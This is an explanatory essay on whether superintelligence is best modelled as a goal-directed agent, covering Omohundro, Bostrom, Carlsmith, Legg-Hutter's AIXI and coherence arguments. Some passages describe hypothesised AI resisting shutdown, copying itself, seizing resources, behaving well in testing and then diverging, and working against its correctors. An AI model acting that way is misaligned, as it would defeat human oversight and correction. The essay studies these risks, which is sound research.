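# Whether superintelligence can be usefully modelled as a goal-directed agent

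## What is assumed when a superintelligence is modelled as a goal-directed agent?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition concerns capability, which is what the system can do when someone gives it a task, and leaves open what it would do without one. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI also assumes that the superintelligence is an agent with goals, which plans years ahead, learns fast and gathers whatever resources its plans require.

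In this literature, agency is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions to bring about outcomes. Researchers disagree about how much agency a superintelligence would have. This matters in practice because someone who expects an agent will worry that it may outmanoeuvre its operators and will want a reliable way to switch it off, while someone who expects a very powerful tool will worry more about who controls it and whether its answers are correct.

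Modelling a superintelligence as a goal-directed agent involves four separate assumptions: that it pursues goals, plans over long horizons, learns rapidly, and acquires resources. Because it is easy to treat one as implying the next, it helps to add them one at a time to a single example.

### One drug designer, with the four parts added in turn

Imagine a system that designs drugs better than any human team. (A system that did only this would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence, but the narrowness makes the steps easier to see.)

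In its plainest form, a molecule-designing system has none of the four parts. A chemist types in the structure of a bacterial protein, and the system returns fifty molecules, each with an estimated chance of binding, a toxicity estimate and a recipe for making it, and then stops. It may search an enormous number of candidate molecules to answer that one query. The search has a target, but the target is a property of the answer (whether the molecule fits the protein), not a state of the world that the system steers towards. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith draws the line in about the same place in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He does not count a system as an agentic planner if it merely generates plans, without choosing its outputs to promote some objective. He does allow that a system which can only answer questions might be an agent if it picks its answers for what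 they will bring about, so the molecule designer is not disqualified by the fact that it cannot act on the world directly.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which an outcome explains and predicts behaviour even when conditions change. Suppose a lab asks a system for a compound that clears an infection in mice, and lets it order tests from a robotic laboratory. The system picks a test, reads the result, drops a family of molecules and orders another test. When a supplier runs out of a reagent, the system finds a different way to make the same compound. The intended outcome, healthy mice, predicts that change, while a record of the system's usual steps would not.

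This is an assigned goal, which someone gave the system for one task and which ends with that task. A standing goal is one that a system keeps across tasks and pursues without being asked, such as keeping bacterial infections as rare as possible worldwide. Carlsmith notes that a system can be an agentic planner once it has a task and still have no ongoing objectives without one. The difference matters a good deal for safety. The assigned goal gives the designer a reason to keep the robotic laboratory running only until the mice recover. The standing goal would make that reason permanent, and the mouse study would be one of many steps toward the goal.

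An assigned goal need not be small or brief; "rid the world of malaria" could be one. A system that only ever receives assigned goals may also have picked up a standing goal during training, and nobody would notice as long as both goals led to the same actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system could behave as intended through training and safety testing, then diverge once in use. The paper also argues that any goal needs a persistent state that tracks which outcome the system prefers. If so, a log of the task is enough to hold an assigned goal, but a standing goal has to be stored somewhere that survives between tasks, either in the trained network or in a long-term memory.

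The goal can come from outside the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could repeatedly ask a pure question-answerer what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out each answer and feed back the results. With a short loop of ordinary software to do this, the plain drug designer would behave much like the goal-directed one.

**Long planning.** A system's planning horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences when choosing an action. With a horizon of a week, a drug-designing system orders the test that will give it the most information by the end of the week. With a horizon of fifteen years, it might pass over the quickest cure because bacteria would evolve resistance to it, or spend the first year building a dataset that makes the next hundred drugs easier to design. It might also start to consider whether the laboratory will still have funding. Bengio and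 colleagues list a short horizon among the ways to keep an AI system from forming complex and dangerous plans.

How far ahead a system plans is hard to infer from its behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long stretches of play, but he thinks it is an open question whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its moves. Training could instead have given it good habits whose benefits happen to come late.

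**Rapid learning.** So far the designer could have been a fixed program. Suppose instead that it changes with every test result, and that it learns other things as readily as chemistry: how regulators read an application, how the laboratory's scheduling software works, which manager signs off on purchases. Its behaviour is then much harder to forecast, even if its goal stays fixed, because a system evaluated in January will have changed by June.

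**Resources.** Finally, the designer acquires more computing power, robots and money. It could file a request that a manager approves, spend a budget it already controls, or run its calculations on machines that belong to somebody else. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) states that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome. How far this holds depends on the goal and the time horizon.

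A system can have some of these parts without the others. The plain designer could learn rapidly, updating on every published assay, and still have no goal. It could also end up with more computing power than any laboratory on Earth without seeking any, because it earned so much that its owners kept buying more. And a designer with all four parts could still seek only what its model of the world includes. Carlsmith calls the missing ingredient strategic awareness, meaning that the models a system plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is a planner by his standard, but it models only the game, so it cannot take into account that someone might unplug it. A superintelligence would presumably know that it could be unplugged, but it would count as strategically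 aware only if it used that knowledge in making its plans.

### Where the picture came from

The modern version goes back to *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. If it were built without special care, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety, because doing so would help it win more chess games.

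In the transcript of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro includes goal-directedness in his definition of intelligence. He defines an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Chess programs had been beating world champions for a decade by then, and none had tried to copy itself. This doesn't refute his argument, because the robot in the example, unlike those programs, can act outside the game and prefers worlds in which it has won more games. But these are additions to skill at chess, just as the four parts are additions to skill at designing drugs.

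Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this model its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on which final goal it has. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation.

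Together they address the problem of predicting what a superintelligence would do if it could have any goal. Bostrom offers three ways to do this. If its designers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If someone made it by copying a human brain, it may have human motives. Otherwise, we can still ask which means would serve almost any goal, even if we know virtually nothing about the system's final goals. This approach assumes that the system reasons from goals to means.

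Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the same argument at length, but the premise is harder to spot there. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book uses three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can, a quantity measured along a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Only the third involves anything like agency. If this criticism is right, the argument needs a further step to get from machines that surpass us at cognitive tasks to machines that pursue means to their ends.

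Carlsmith uses a comparison with nuclear contamination to explain why goal-directedness matters in arguments about risk. Contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable agent with the wrong objectives would also work against the people trying to correct it. A system that doesn't seek power can still do great harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and people have a chance to notice and fix the fault. His six-premise argument for catastrophe therefore starts from systems that combine advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He also lists unclear thinking about concepts like agency among the main ways such arguments might mislead.

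### Agency by degrees

Almost everyone who has carefully defined agency treats it as a matter of degree, but the published lists of its features differ. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that AI research has no standard definition of "agent", and they sort existing tests of AI agents under five dimensions.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives the most down-to-earth list, with four characteristics that raise a system's agency, especially in combination. One is underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still have no agency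 in the paper's sense, because it acts only within the factory and affects only the product it was built to make.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent and have goals, but has no affordances. They claim that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems on four scales and draws up a profile for each, so a Waymo robotaxi and a chatbot can differ in the kind of agency they have as well as the amount. A longer list in the alignment literature has six traits and concentrates on how the system thinks, including whether it understands that it is part of the world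 and whether its goals extend to effects far away and far in the future.

| List | Components of agency | Which of the four parts appear |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Agentic planning; strategic awareness | Goals; planning, with no minimum horizon |
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification; directness of impact; goal-directedness; long-term planning | Goals; long planning |
| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances; goal-directedness; intelligence | Goals; learning, as part of intelligence |
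| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy; efficacy; goal complexity; generality | Goals |
| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction; learning and adaptation; autonomy; goal-directed behaviour; temporal coherence | Goals; learning |
| Six-trait list | Self-awareness; planning; consequentialism; scale; coherence; flexibility | Goals; long planning |

Goals appear in every row, but long-term planning and learning appear in only some. Carlsmith explicitly says that his planners need not have long-term objectives or be able to learn once in use. No row includes acquiring resources. Leaving it out seems right, because it is a forecast about what agents will do, and putting it in the definition would assume the conclusion. The four-part picture therefore combines a core of goals and planning, a capability (learning) that makes the core more formidable, and a prediction that the agent will acquire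 resources.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that a superintelligence would be an agent may mean any of three things. Two of them are versions of the "bundling claim" that high capability and strong agency occur together.

The logical version is that nothing could be superhumanly good at nearly everything without pursuing goals. Omohundro's definition makes this true by stipulation. As a claim about the world, it is very strong, and one coherent design for a superhuman system without goals would refute it. The plain drug designer is a possible small-scale counterexample, and oracles (systems that only answer questions) are a more general one.

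The causal version is that training and markets will produce superintelligence and goal-directedness together, even if one is logically possible without the other. The mere possibility of a non-agentic design doesn't count against this version, because it concerns what people will actually build. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agency: planning is useful for many of the tasks people want done, agents may be the cheapest systems to build with the available techniques, and agency may arise as a by-product of sophistication. He also gives reasons for doubt, including that many tasks don't seem to need agency and that specialised systems may need it less. One can consistently accept the causal version and reject the logical one, as Bengio and colleagues do. They think that commercial and military competition is selecting for more agentic systems, and they propose a powerful non-agentic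 system as the alternative.

The third claim is that modelling a superintelligence as a goal-directed agent is worthwhile even if neither version of the bundling claim holds strictly. We often model people this way. Carlsmith observes that, whether or not a human brain really contains objectives and a world-model, people do something close enough to planning that we can at least sometimes predict them as if it did. He requires only the same of an AI system.

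### What would make the model useful

"Useful" needs some content, or the third claim can never fail. Three tests give it some.

The agent model should predict behaviour better than rival models do. Suppose the lab cuts off the drug designer's access to the robotic laboratory halfway through the mouse study. If the drug designer is a goal-directed agent, it should look for another laboratory. If it is an instrument, it should return an error. If it mainly imitates the human chemists in its training data, it should email the supervisor to apologise. These predictions differ, and someone could test them. If we can find a goal that fits the behaviour only after seeing it, the behaviour is not evidence for the agent model.

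The model should fit the systems that people are likely to build. A model could be accurate about a chess robot that rewrites its own code but be little help in understanding a company's fleet of drug-design AIs, each of which keeps its assigned goal for less than a week. Engineering and commerce affect which systems get built, so whether the model fits can change from one year to the next.

A useful model should guide sensible precautions while the facts are still unknown. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle: where the possible harm is extreme and nobody can establish its likelihood, one should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. A model can pass this test with a mediocre record of prediction, much as a fire code is worth having in a building that never burns. It can fail by drawing attention to the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues discuss the objection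 that describing software as an agent distracts from the responsibility of the people who build it. They reply that the label shifts no responsibility and corrects the mistaken belief that developers fully control what their systems do. For the drug designer, a useful model would have to help the lab decide which safeguard to adopt first: a limit on what the system may order, a limit on how far ahead it plans, or a closer check on the chemist who types in the protein.

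## Does the formal definition of intelligence already assume an agent?

Omohundro defined intelligence to include goal-seeking. The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence seems to do the same, though with far more argument behind it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into an equation, and researchers at Google DeepMind still base their account of superintelligence on it. If the equation captures intelligence as such, the logical version of the bundling claim is close to a mathematical truth. But if it includes an agent and goals only because Legg and Hutter chose to include them, it can't show whether a superintelligence would have goals.

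### The Legg-Hutter measure

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's situation is. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent's policy, the rule that selects its next action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and the sum (Σ) runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

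The weight is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure on which guessing 10 scores better on average.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4 and 1/32. A policy that earns 0.9 in the simple one and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. A second policy that earns 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/32, or about 0.153. The second policy has a higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.5) but a lower score, because the simple environment counts eight times as much.

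The measure also favours breadth over depth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, is useless in nearly every environment except chess. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude program that records which actions have tended to earn reward after which observations. This program takes the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. By their measure, it is more intelligent than Deep Blue because it can learn a little of the structure in almost any environment.

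### Where reward, horizon and learning enter

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At each step k, AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment and that reproduces everything it has seen so far. For each policy it might follow from here on, it works out

Σ 2^(−length of q) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

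where the bracket is the reward that the policy would collect in environment q between now and step m. It picks the policy with the highest total, takes that policy's next action, sees what happens, drops the programs that no longer fit, and starts again.

Nobody can run AIXI, but its formula contains three of the four parts of the agent picture. The bracketed sum of rewards is the goal, and m is the planning horizon. The sum over programs makes learning rapid, because each observation immediately rules out the programs that would have produced something else. The formula has no term for the fourth part, resources, so AIXI would gather them only where the remaining programs predict that doing so would bring more reward.

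The horizon is a choice. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads afterwards. Which agent is better depends on how much we care about late rewards, and we can't work that out from the concept of intelligence. A common remedy is to shrink the value of future rewards by a fixed factor per step. But with a factor of 0.95 the agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon because some task will always need a longer one. They rely instead on the cap on total reward, so that how much early and late rewards are worth depends on each environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter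 among its co-authors, acknowledges that for tasks with no fixed end there is no uniquely best way to trade near rewards against distant ones, so someone has to choose.

Planning similarly helps an agent score highly because some of the environments reward it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for one step with no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will choose to rest.

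They argue separately for including a goal. They allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without any objective, but say its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a good reason for a tester to set goals, but a weak reason to think the system being tested has any. A chemist can set the goal and test how good the plain drug designer is by giving it proteins and checking the molecules it produces.

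Legg and Hutter's framework allows for such a system. A policy can be any function from histories to actions, even an impossibly large look-up table, and they say they do not care what happens inside. The environment supplies the reward, which differs from one environment to the next, so it is closer to an assigned goal than to a standing one. The "agent" in their definition is therefore only something that receives inputs, produces outputs and gets a score. An agent in the stronger sense, one that searches through possible futures for the most reward, appears only with AIXI.

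Hutter's earlier article makes the bolder claim that it is sufficient to study goal-driven AI, because most or all known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximising some utility function. But describing a skill this way doesn't show that the skill needs a goal, since we could also describe a pocket calculator as maximising the number of correct sums.

### The same mathematics without a goal

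Without the bracket of rewards, AIXI's formula is essentially Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The method takes every program that would have produced the data so far, weights each by 2^(−length), and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible next symbol. If the rule "add 2" took 10 bits to write down and the polynomial took 30, 10 would get about a million times as much weight as 58.

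Solomonoff induction is about as good as a predictor could be. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that it converges to correct beliefs whenever the data come from a computable source. For a deterministic sequence x of zeros and ones, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) limits the number of mistakes to at most K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program for x.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) treats the two methods as closely related, deriving Solomonoff induction from four principles and AIXI from extended versions of the same four. But in Solomonoff's setting the sequence continues in the same way whatever the predictor says, so the predictor cannot influence it and has no reason to plan. One could call being right the predictor's goal, but a penalty for wrong predictions only grades its output. The assumption that predictions don't affect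 the sequence can fail in use, because people act on the predictions they receive. Genewein and colleagues count a question-answering model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text.

Good performance is harder to guarantee once outputs can change what happens next. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action leads either to heaven, with full reward for ever, or to hell, with none, and the agent can't know which action leads where. No single policy does well in both versions of this world. In another example, only one of many actions ever earns a reward, and the agent has to try them one at a time. If the right action takes 20 bits to describe, the search may take about a million attempts, while a predictor makes at most 20 mistakes on a sequence that takes 20 bits to describe. Hutter concludes that complexity alone gives useful error bounds for prediction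 but not for action. AIXI is therefore more than a perfect predictor. Hutter had to add a reward and a planner, and in doing so he lost the strongest guarantees.

Legg and Hutter knew of a formal definition of intelligence that doesn't involve action, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test. It rests on mathematics similar to theirs, and the test-taker has to continue letter sequences of measured complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 (the next letter is m), and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 (the next letter is g). People have taken the test with sensible results, and Legg and Hutter call it the only formal definition they know of that had produced a usable test. They object that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

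They can add that their measure leaves nothing out, since interactive environments include, as a special case, those the agent cannot influence. The measure does cover those environments, but a perfect predictor that did nothing except predict would still score badly overall, because the score would measure its behaviour rather than its understanding of the world.

### Fast learners and competent systems

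Legg and Hutter also chose deliberately to favour fast learning. When they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, they attribute the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience, and treat intelligence as how quickly one adapts. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes task-focused AI services as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent. He objects that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence, because they use competent adults as the yardstick while "intelligence" often means the capacity to learn. He considers the two separable both in principle and in practice.

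Genewein and colleagues, working within the AIXI tradition, argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it is fairly compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together. Both should be scored over a whole lifetime, including their early mistakes. A comparison with a finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data first.

A finished language model usually has fixed weights. It can adapt to what it reads during a conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same place. Such a model could know more medicine than any doctor and still learn less from a year on the wards than a trainee does. If a lab retrains its drug-design system each month on the latest test results, the rapid learner is the retraining procedure, and the system that designs the molecules stays the same between updates. A safety test done just after one update therefore still applies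 until the next. This would no longer be true if systems updated themselves continually in use, which Genewein and colleagues describe as a very active area of research.

The report's working definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. On a single problem, the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The 2010 limit prevents the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem.) Under this definition, a single superintelligence could be millions of copies working in parallel. The definition mentions neither goals nor speed of learning, and the report says elsewhere that high capability without agency is theoretically possible. The report uses the Legg-Hutter score as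 formal grounding but says that it does not use the score literally.

### How much the upper bound says

Defenders of AIXI can accept all this and still value it as an upper bound. Extrapolating from today's systems is risky because a superintelligence may work quite differently. AIXI lets us reason from an upper limit instead, since no system of any design can earn more expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Genewein and colleagues view superintelligences as increasingly close approximations to this limit.

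The bound is valid, but partly because of how the measure was built. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI was certain to rank first.

The ranking also depends on the programming language in which we measure complexity. If a different language swapped the complexities of the two environments in the worked example, the first would take 5 bits and the second 2. The first policy would then score about 0.053 and the second about 0.241, reversing the ranking. Legg and Hutter expect changes between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but a contrived choice can make even AIXI behave badly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "dogmatic" set of weights under which AIXI sticks to any given computable policy, as long as the reward it expects does not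 fall too close to zero. That policy could be to do nothing, so the theoretically perfect agent need not show any initiative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights.

Another problem is the computing time required. Hutter designed a cut-down version of AIXI, called AIXItl, that does better than any other agent with a program of at most l bits and a computing time of at most t. Its own running time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of text, this multiplies t by roughly 10^30. Even estimating the score is difficult. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is not straightforward to build a practical test from a measure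 that is computable only asymptotically.

A system could score very close to the bound and still be bad at medicine or engineering. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe adds at most 2^(−100) to the score, and a realistic description of a hospital or a chemistry laboratory would probably be far longer. Failing completely at a billion such tasks would lower the score by less than a billionth of a billionth of a point. The obvious fix is to count only tasks that people care about, but Genewein and colleagues note that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. A gentler version would keep every task and give the relevant ones more weight.

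They acknowledge that such limits may mean little in practice. Perfect chess would require an impossibly large search, so no superintelligence will play provably perfect chess, but programs already play extremely well without it. Even with better approximations, the bound would not show whether a superintelligence would be a planner, a predictor or a look-up table, because it applies equally to all three.

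## Must a highly competent system behave as if it had one consistent goal?

Legg and Hutter built reward into their measure. A second formal argument is meant to avoid that step. Its only premise is that a highly competent system won't throw away things it values, and its conclusion is that such a system must behave as if it were maximising a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Writers on AI call this the coherence argument, because choices are coherent when a single utility function could describe them all. If the argument works, a highly capable system will at least behave as if it were pursuing a goal, whatever it is like inside.

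### Three trades and three dollars

Suppose a system prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and will pay a dollar to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B for a dollar. The system accepts, then pays a second dollar to exchange B for C and a third to exchange C for A. It now holds A again and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over. By the system's preferences, each trade was an improvement worth at least a dollar, so it won't find the fault by checking its trades one at a time.

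Philosophers call this a money pump. The simple version works on a system that takes each offer as it comes. A system that foresaw all three offers could stop before completing the cycle, so philosophers have designed more careful versions to work even on someone who knows every offer in advance.

Circular preferences are only one kind of inconsistency. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can describe a system's preferences if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. The conditions concern "lotteries", meaning options whose outcome may be uncertain, such as giving someone a new drug.

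- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the system either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the system prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the system ranks X above Y and Y above Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it settles the matter.

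The drug designer illustrates how these conditions produce numbers. Suppose it ranks three results for a patient, from best to worst: full recovery, relief of symptoms, and no effect. We give recovery a utility of 1 and no effect a utility of 0. The conditions guarantee that the system is indifferent between certain relief and some gamble between recovery and no effect. Say that gamble has a 70% chance of recovery, so relief gets a utility of 0.7. Now a new compound offers a 50% chance of recovery, a 30% chance of relief and a 20% chance of no effect. Independence lets us replace relief with the equally good gamble, so the compound is worth as much as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71 chance of recovery. This is the compound's expected utility. It is slightly more than 0.7, so the system should choose the new compound over one that brings certain relief. Ranking every lottery by expected utility reproduces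 all of the system's preferences.

The numbers are a compact description of what the system would choose. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to describe the system's choices among all of them. The system doesn't have to store the numbers or calculate with them.

The theorem itself is not about losing money, so defenders of the coherence argument try to show separately that a system that breaks one of its conditions is open to a money pump. The circle of A, B and C breaks transitivity. A system that breaks independence can lose money too. Suppose it prefers X to Y, but prefers a ticket that gives Y on heads and Z on tails to one that gives X on heads and Z on tails. It starts with the X ticket and pays a dollar to swap it for the Y ticket. If the coin lands heads, it gets Y and pays another dollar to exchange it for X, which the first ticket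 would have given it for free. If the coin lands tails, it has paid a dollar and gets the same Z it would have got anyway.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley traces the use of coherence arguments in AI to a 2007 paper by Omohundro and rejects the usual reasoning, which has two premises. The first is that an agent is liable to choose a dominated strategy unless it behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these systems will behave like maximisers of expected utility. Authors typically add that such maximisers will probably look goal-directed, seek power and resources, and resist being shut down.

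Eliezer Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known advocate in AI safety, defends the middle premise by arguing that if we can predict that a superintelligence will make some blunder, it can presumably predict this too, and correct it. This is reasonable for errors that are both serious and easy to see. The argument is weaker for small errors, because a system might sensibly leave an inconsistency alone when fixing it would use more resources than the inconsistency wastes.

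### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion places no limit on how a system will behave. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the system's complete history of observations and actions, and 0 to every other history. The system's behaviour maximises this function.

Suppose a robot's motors are wired to a random number generator, and in three seconds it twitches left, right and right again. If we assign a score of 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences, the robot is a perfect maximiser. The trader that pays three dollars to get back to A is also a perfect maximiser if we assign 1 to that history. The construction also works if we know what a system would have done in circumstances that never arose. At each step, we assign 1 to the action it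 would take given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other action.

So "this system maximises some utility function" is true of a twitching robot, a rock and a superintelligence alike. AI Impacts' *What Do Coherence Arguments Imply About the Behavior of Advanced AI?* (2021) accepts this and concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness. Shah argues that even a twitching robot could in principle be intelligent, since it might know exactly how to bring about many different outcomes and never use this knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but only because of what people want from machines. He rejects the claim that mathematics alone shows that an intelligent system must have goals, though he thinks it likely that people will build goal-directed systems anyway.

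*Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior*, a reply by Ronny Fernandez, grants that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore a connection is to require that the utility function depend only on what the system holds at the end, and that more money always be better. Ending with A is then better than ending with A and three dollars less, whatever A, B and C are worth. No such utility function can make the circular trades optimal, so the money pump argument works again.

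But we need a reason to think that a superintelligence would have preferences of this restricted kind. Yudkowsky argues that training would produce them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, usually scores a system on outcomes. Strategies that go in circles score badly, so training should remove any preference for them, much as natural selection did in animals. He thinks Shah's objection misses this, because a system could keep an overriding preference for one peculiar history only if training had somehow failed to remove it.

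This is a good reason to expect some interest in outcomes, but it depends on how developers train their systems and only a little on the theorem. Shah similarly says that once we have an independent reason to believe a system cares about outcomes, we no longer need a coherence argument to conclude that it has goals. Yudkowsky's reply therefore supports the causal version of the bundling claim but not the logical version.

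Another possible justification is that money, energy and computing time help with almost anything, so a system that wastes them will achieve less. This is true of a system that is trying to achieve something. Suppose the drug designer follows a rule that two laboratories must test every compound, even when the first has already given a clear answer. It wastes nearly half its testing budget if judged by compounds found per dollar, but nothing if it prefers to follow the rule. Someone who assumed that only outcomes could matter to it would expect it to drop the second test as it became more capable, and might well be wrong.

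The restriction can also be too tight, because we often care about how a result came about. A snapshot of the world at one moment may not show whether a laboratory kept its promises to the volunteers in a drug trial, so a utility function over snapshots can leave this out. A utility function over whole histories can include it, but such functions can fit any behaviour. In practice, a proposed goal is informative when it is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Healthy mice" is a short description, and it helps us predict what the drug designer will do when a supplier runs out of a reagent. The utility function that favours left-right-right only restates the robot's behaviour, so it doesn't help us predict the fourth twitch. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write down has to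 be fairly simple.

*What Do Coherence Arguments Actually Prove About Agentic Behavior?* (2024), which collects earlier contributions to the debate, attributes an intermediate position to Steven Byrnes, who argues that powerful agents will care about future states of the world at least to some extent. Such an agent could also care about rules and procedures, and how it weighs these against future states would then matter more than whether it is coherent.

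### Preferences with gaps

Shah accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a competent system would look like a maximiser, but Thornley denies this. He reviews the results that AI researchers cite as coherence theorems and finds that none shows that every agent who isn't a maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy. "Dutch book" arguments show how a bookmaker can exploit someone with inconsistent degrees of belief, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions in 2022, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity depend on the fourth condition, completeness.

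A great deal therefore depends on completeness, the assumption that an agent ranks every pair of options, if only as equally good. A system can choose between two options without ranking them. Thornley tests for this by making one option slightly better and checking whether that settles the choice. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, you will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. If you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with even one such gap violates completeness, so no utility function can describe its preferences.

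An agent like this can avoid being exploited, even though its preferences allow trades that lose money. Suppose it starts with the egg and 100 dollars. It doesn't prefer this to the album, so it may agree to swap. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg and 99 dollars, so it may swap again, and it has then lost a dollar for nothing. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley suggests a rule against choosing anything the agent strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg and 100 dollars for the album won't swap the album for the egg and 99 dollars.

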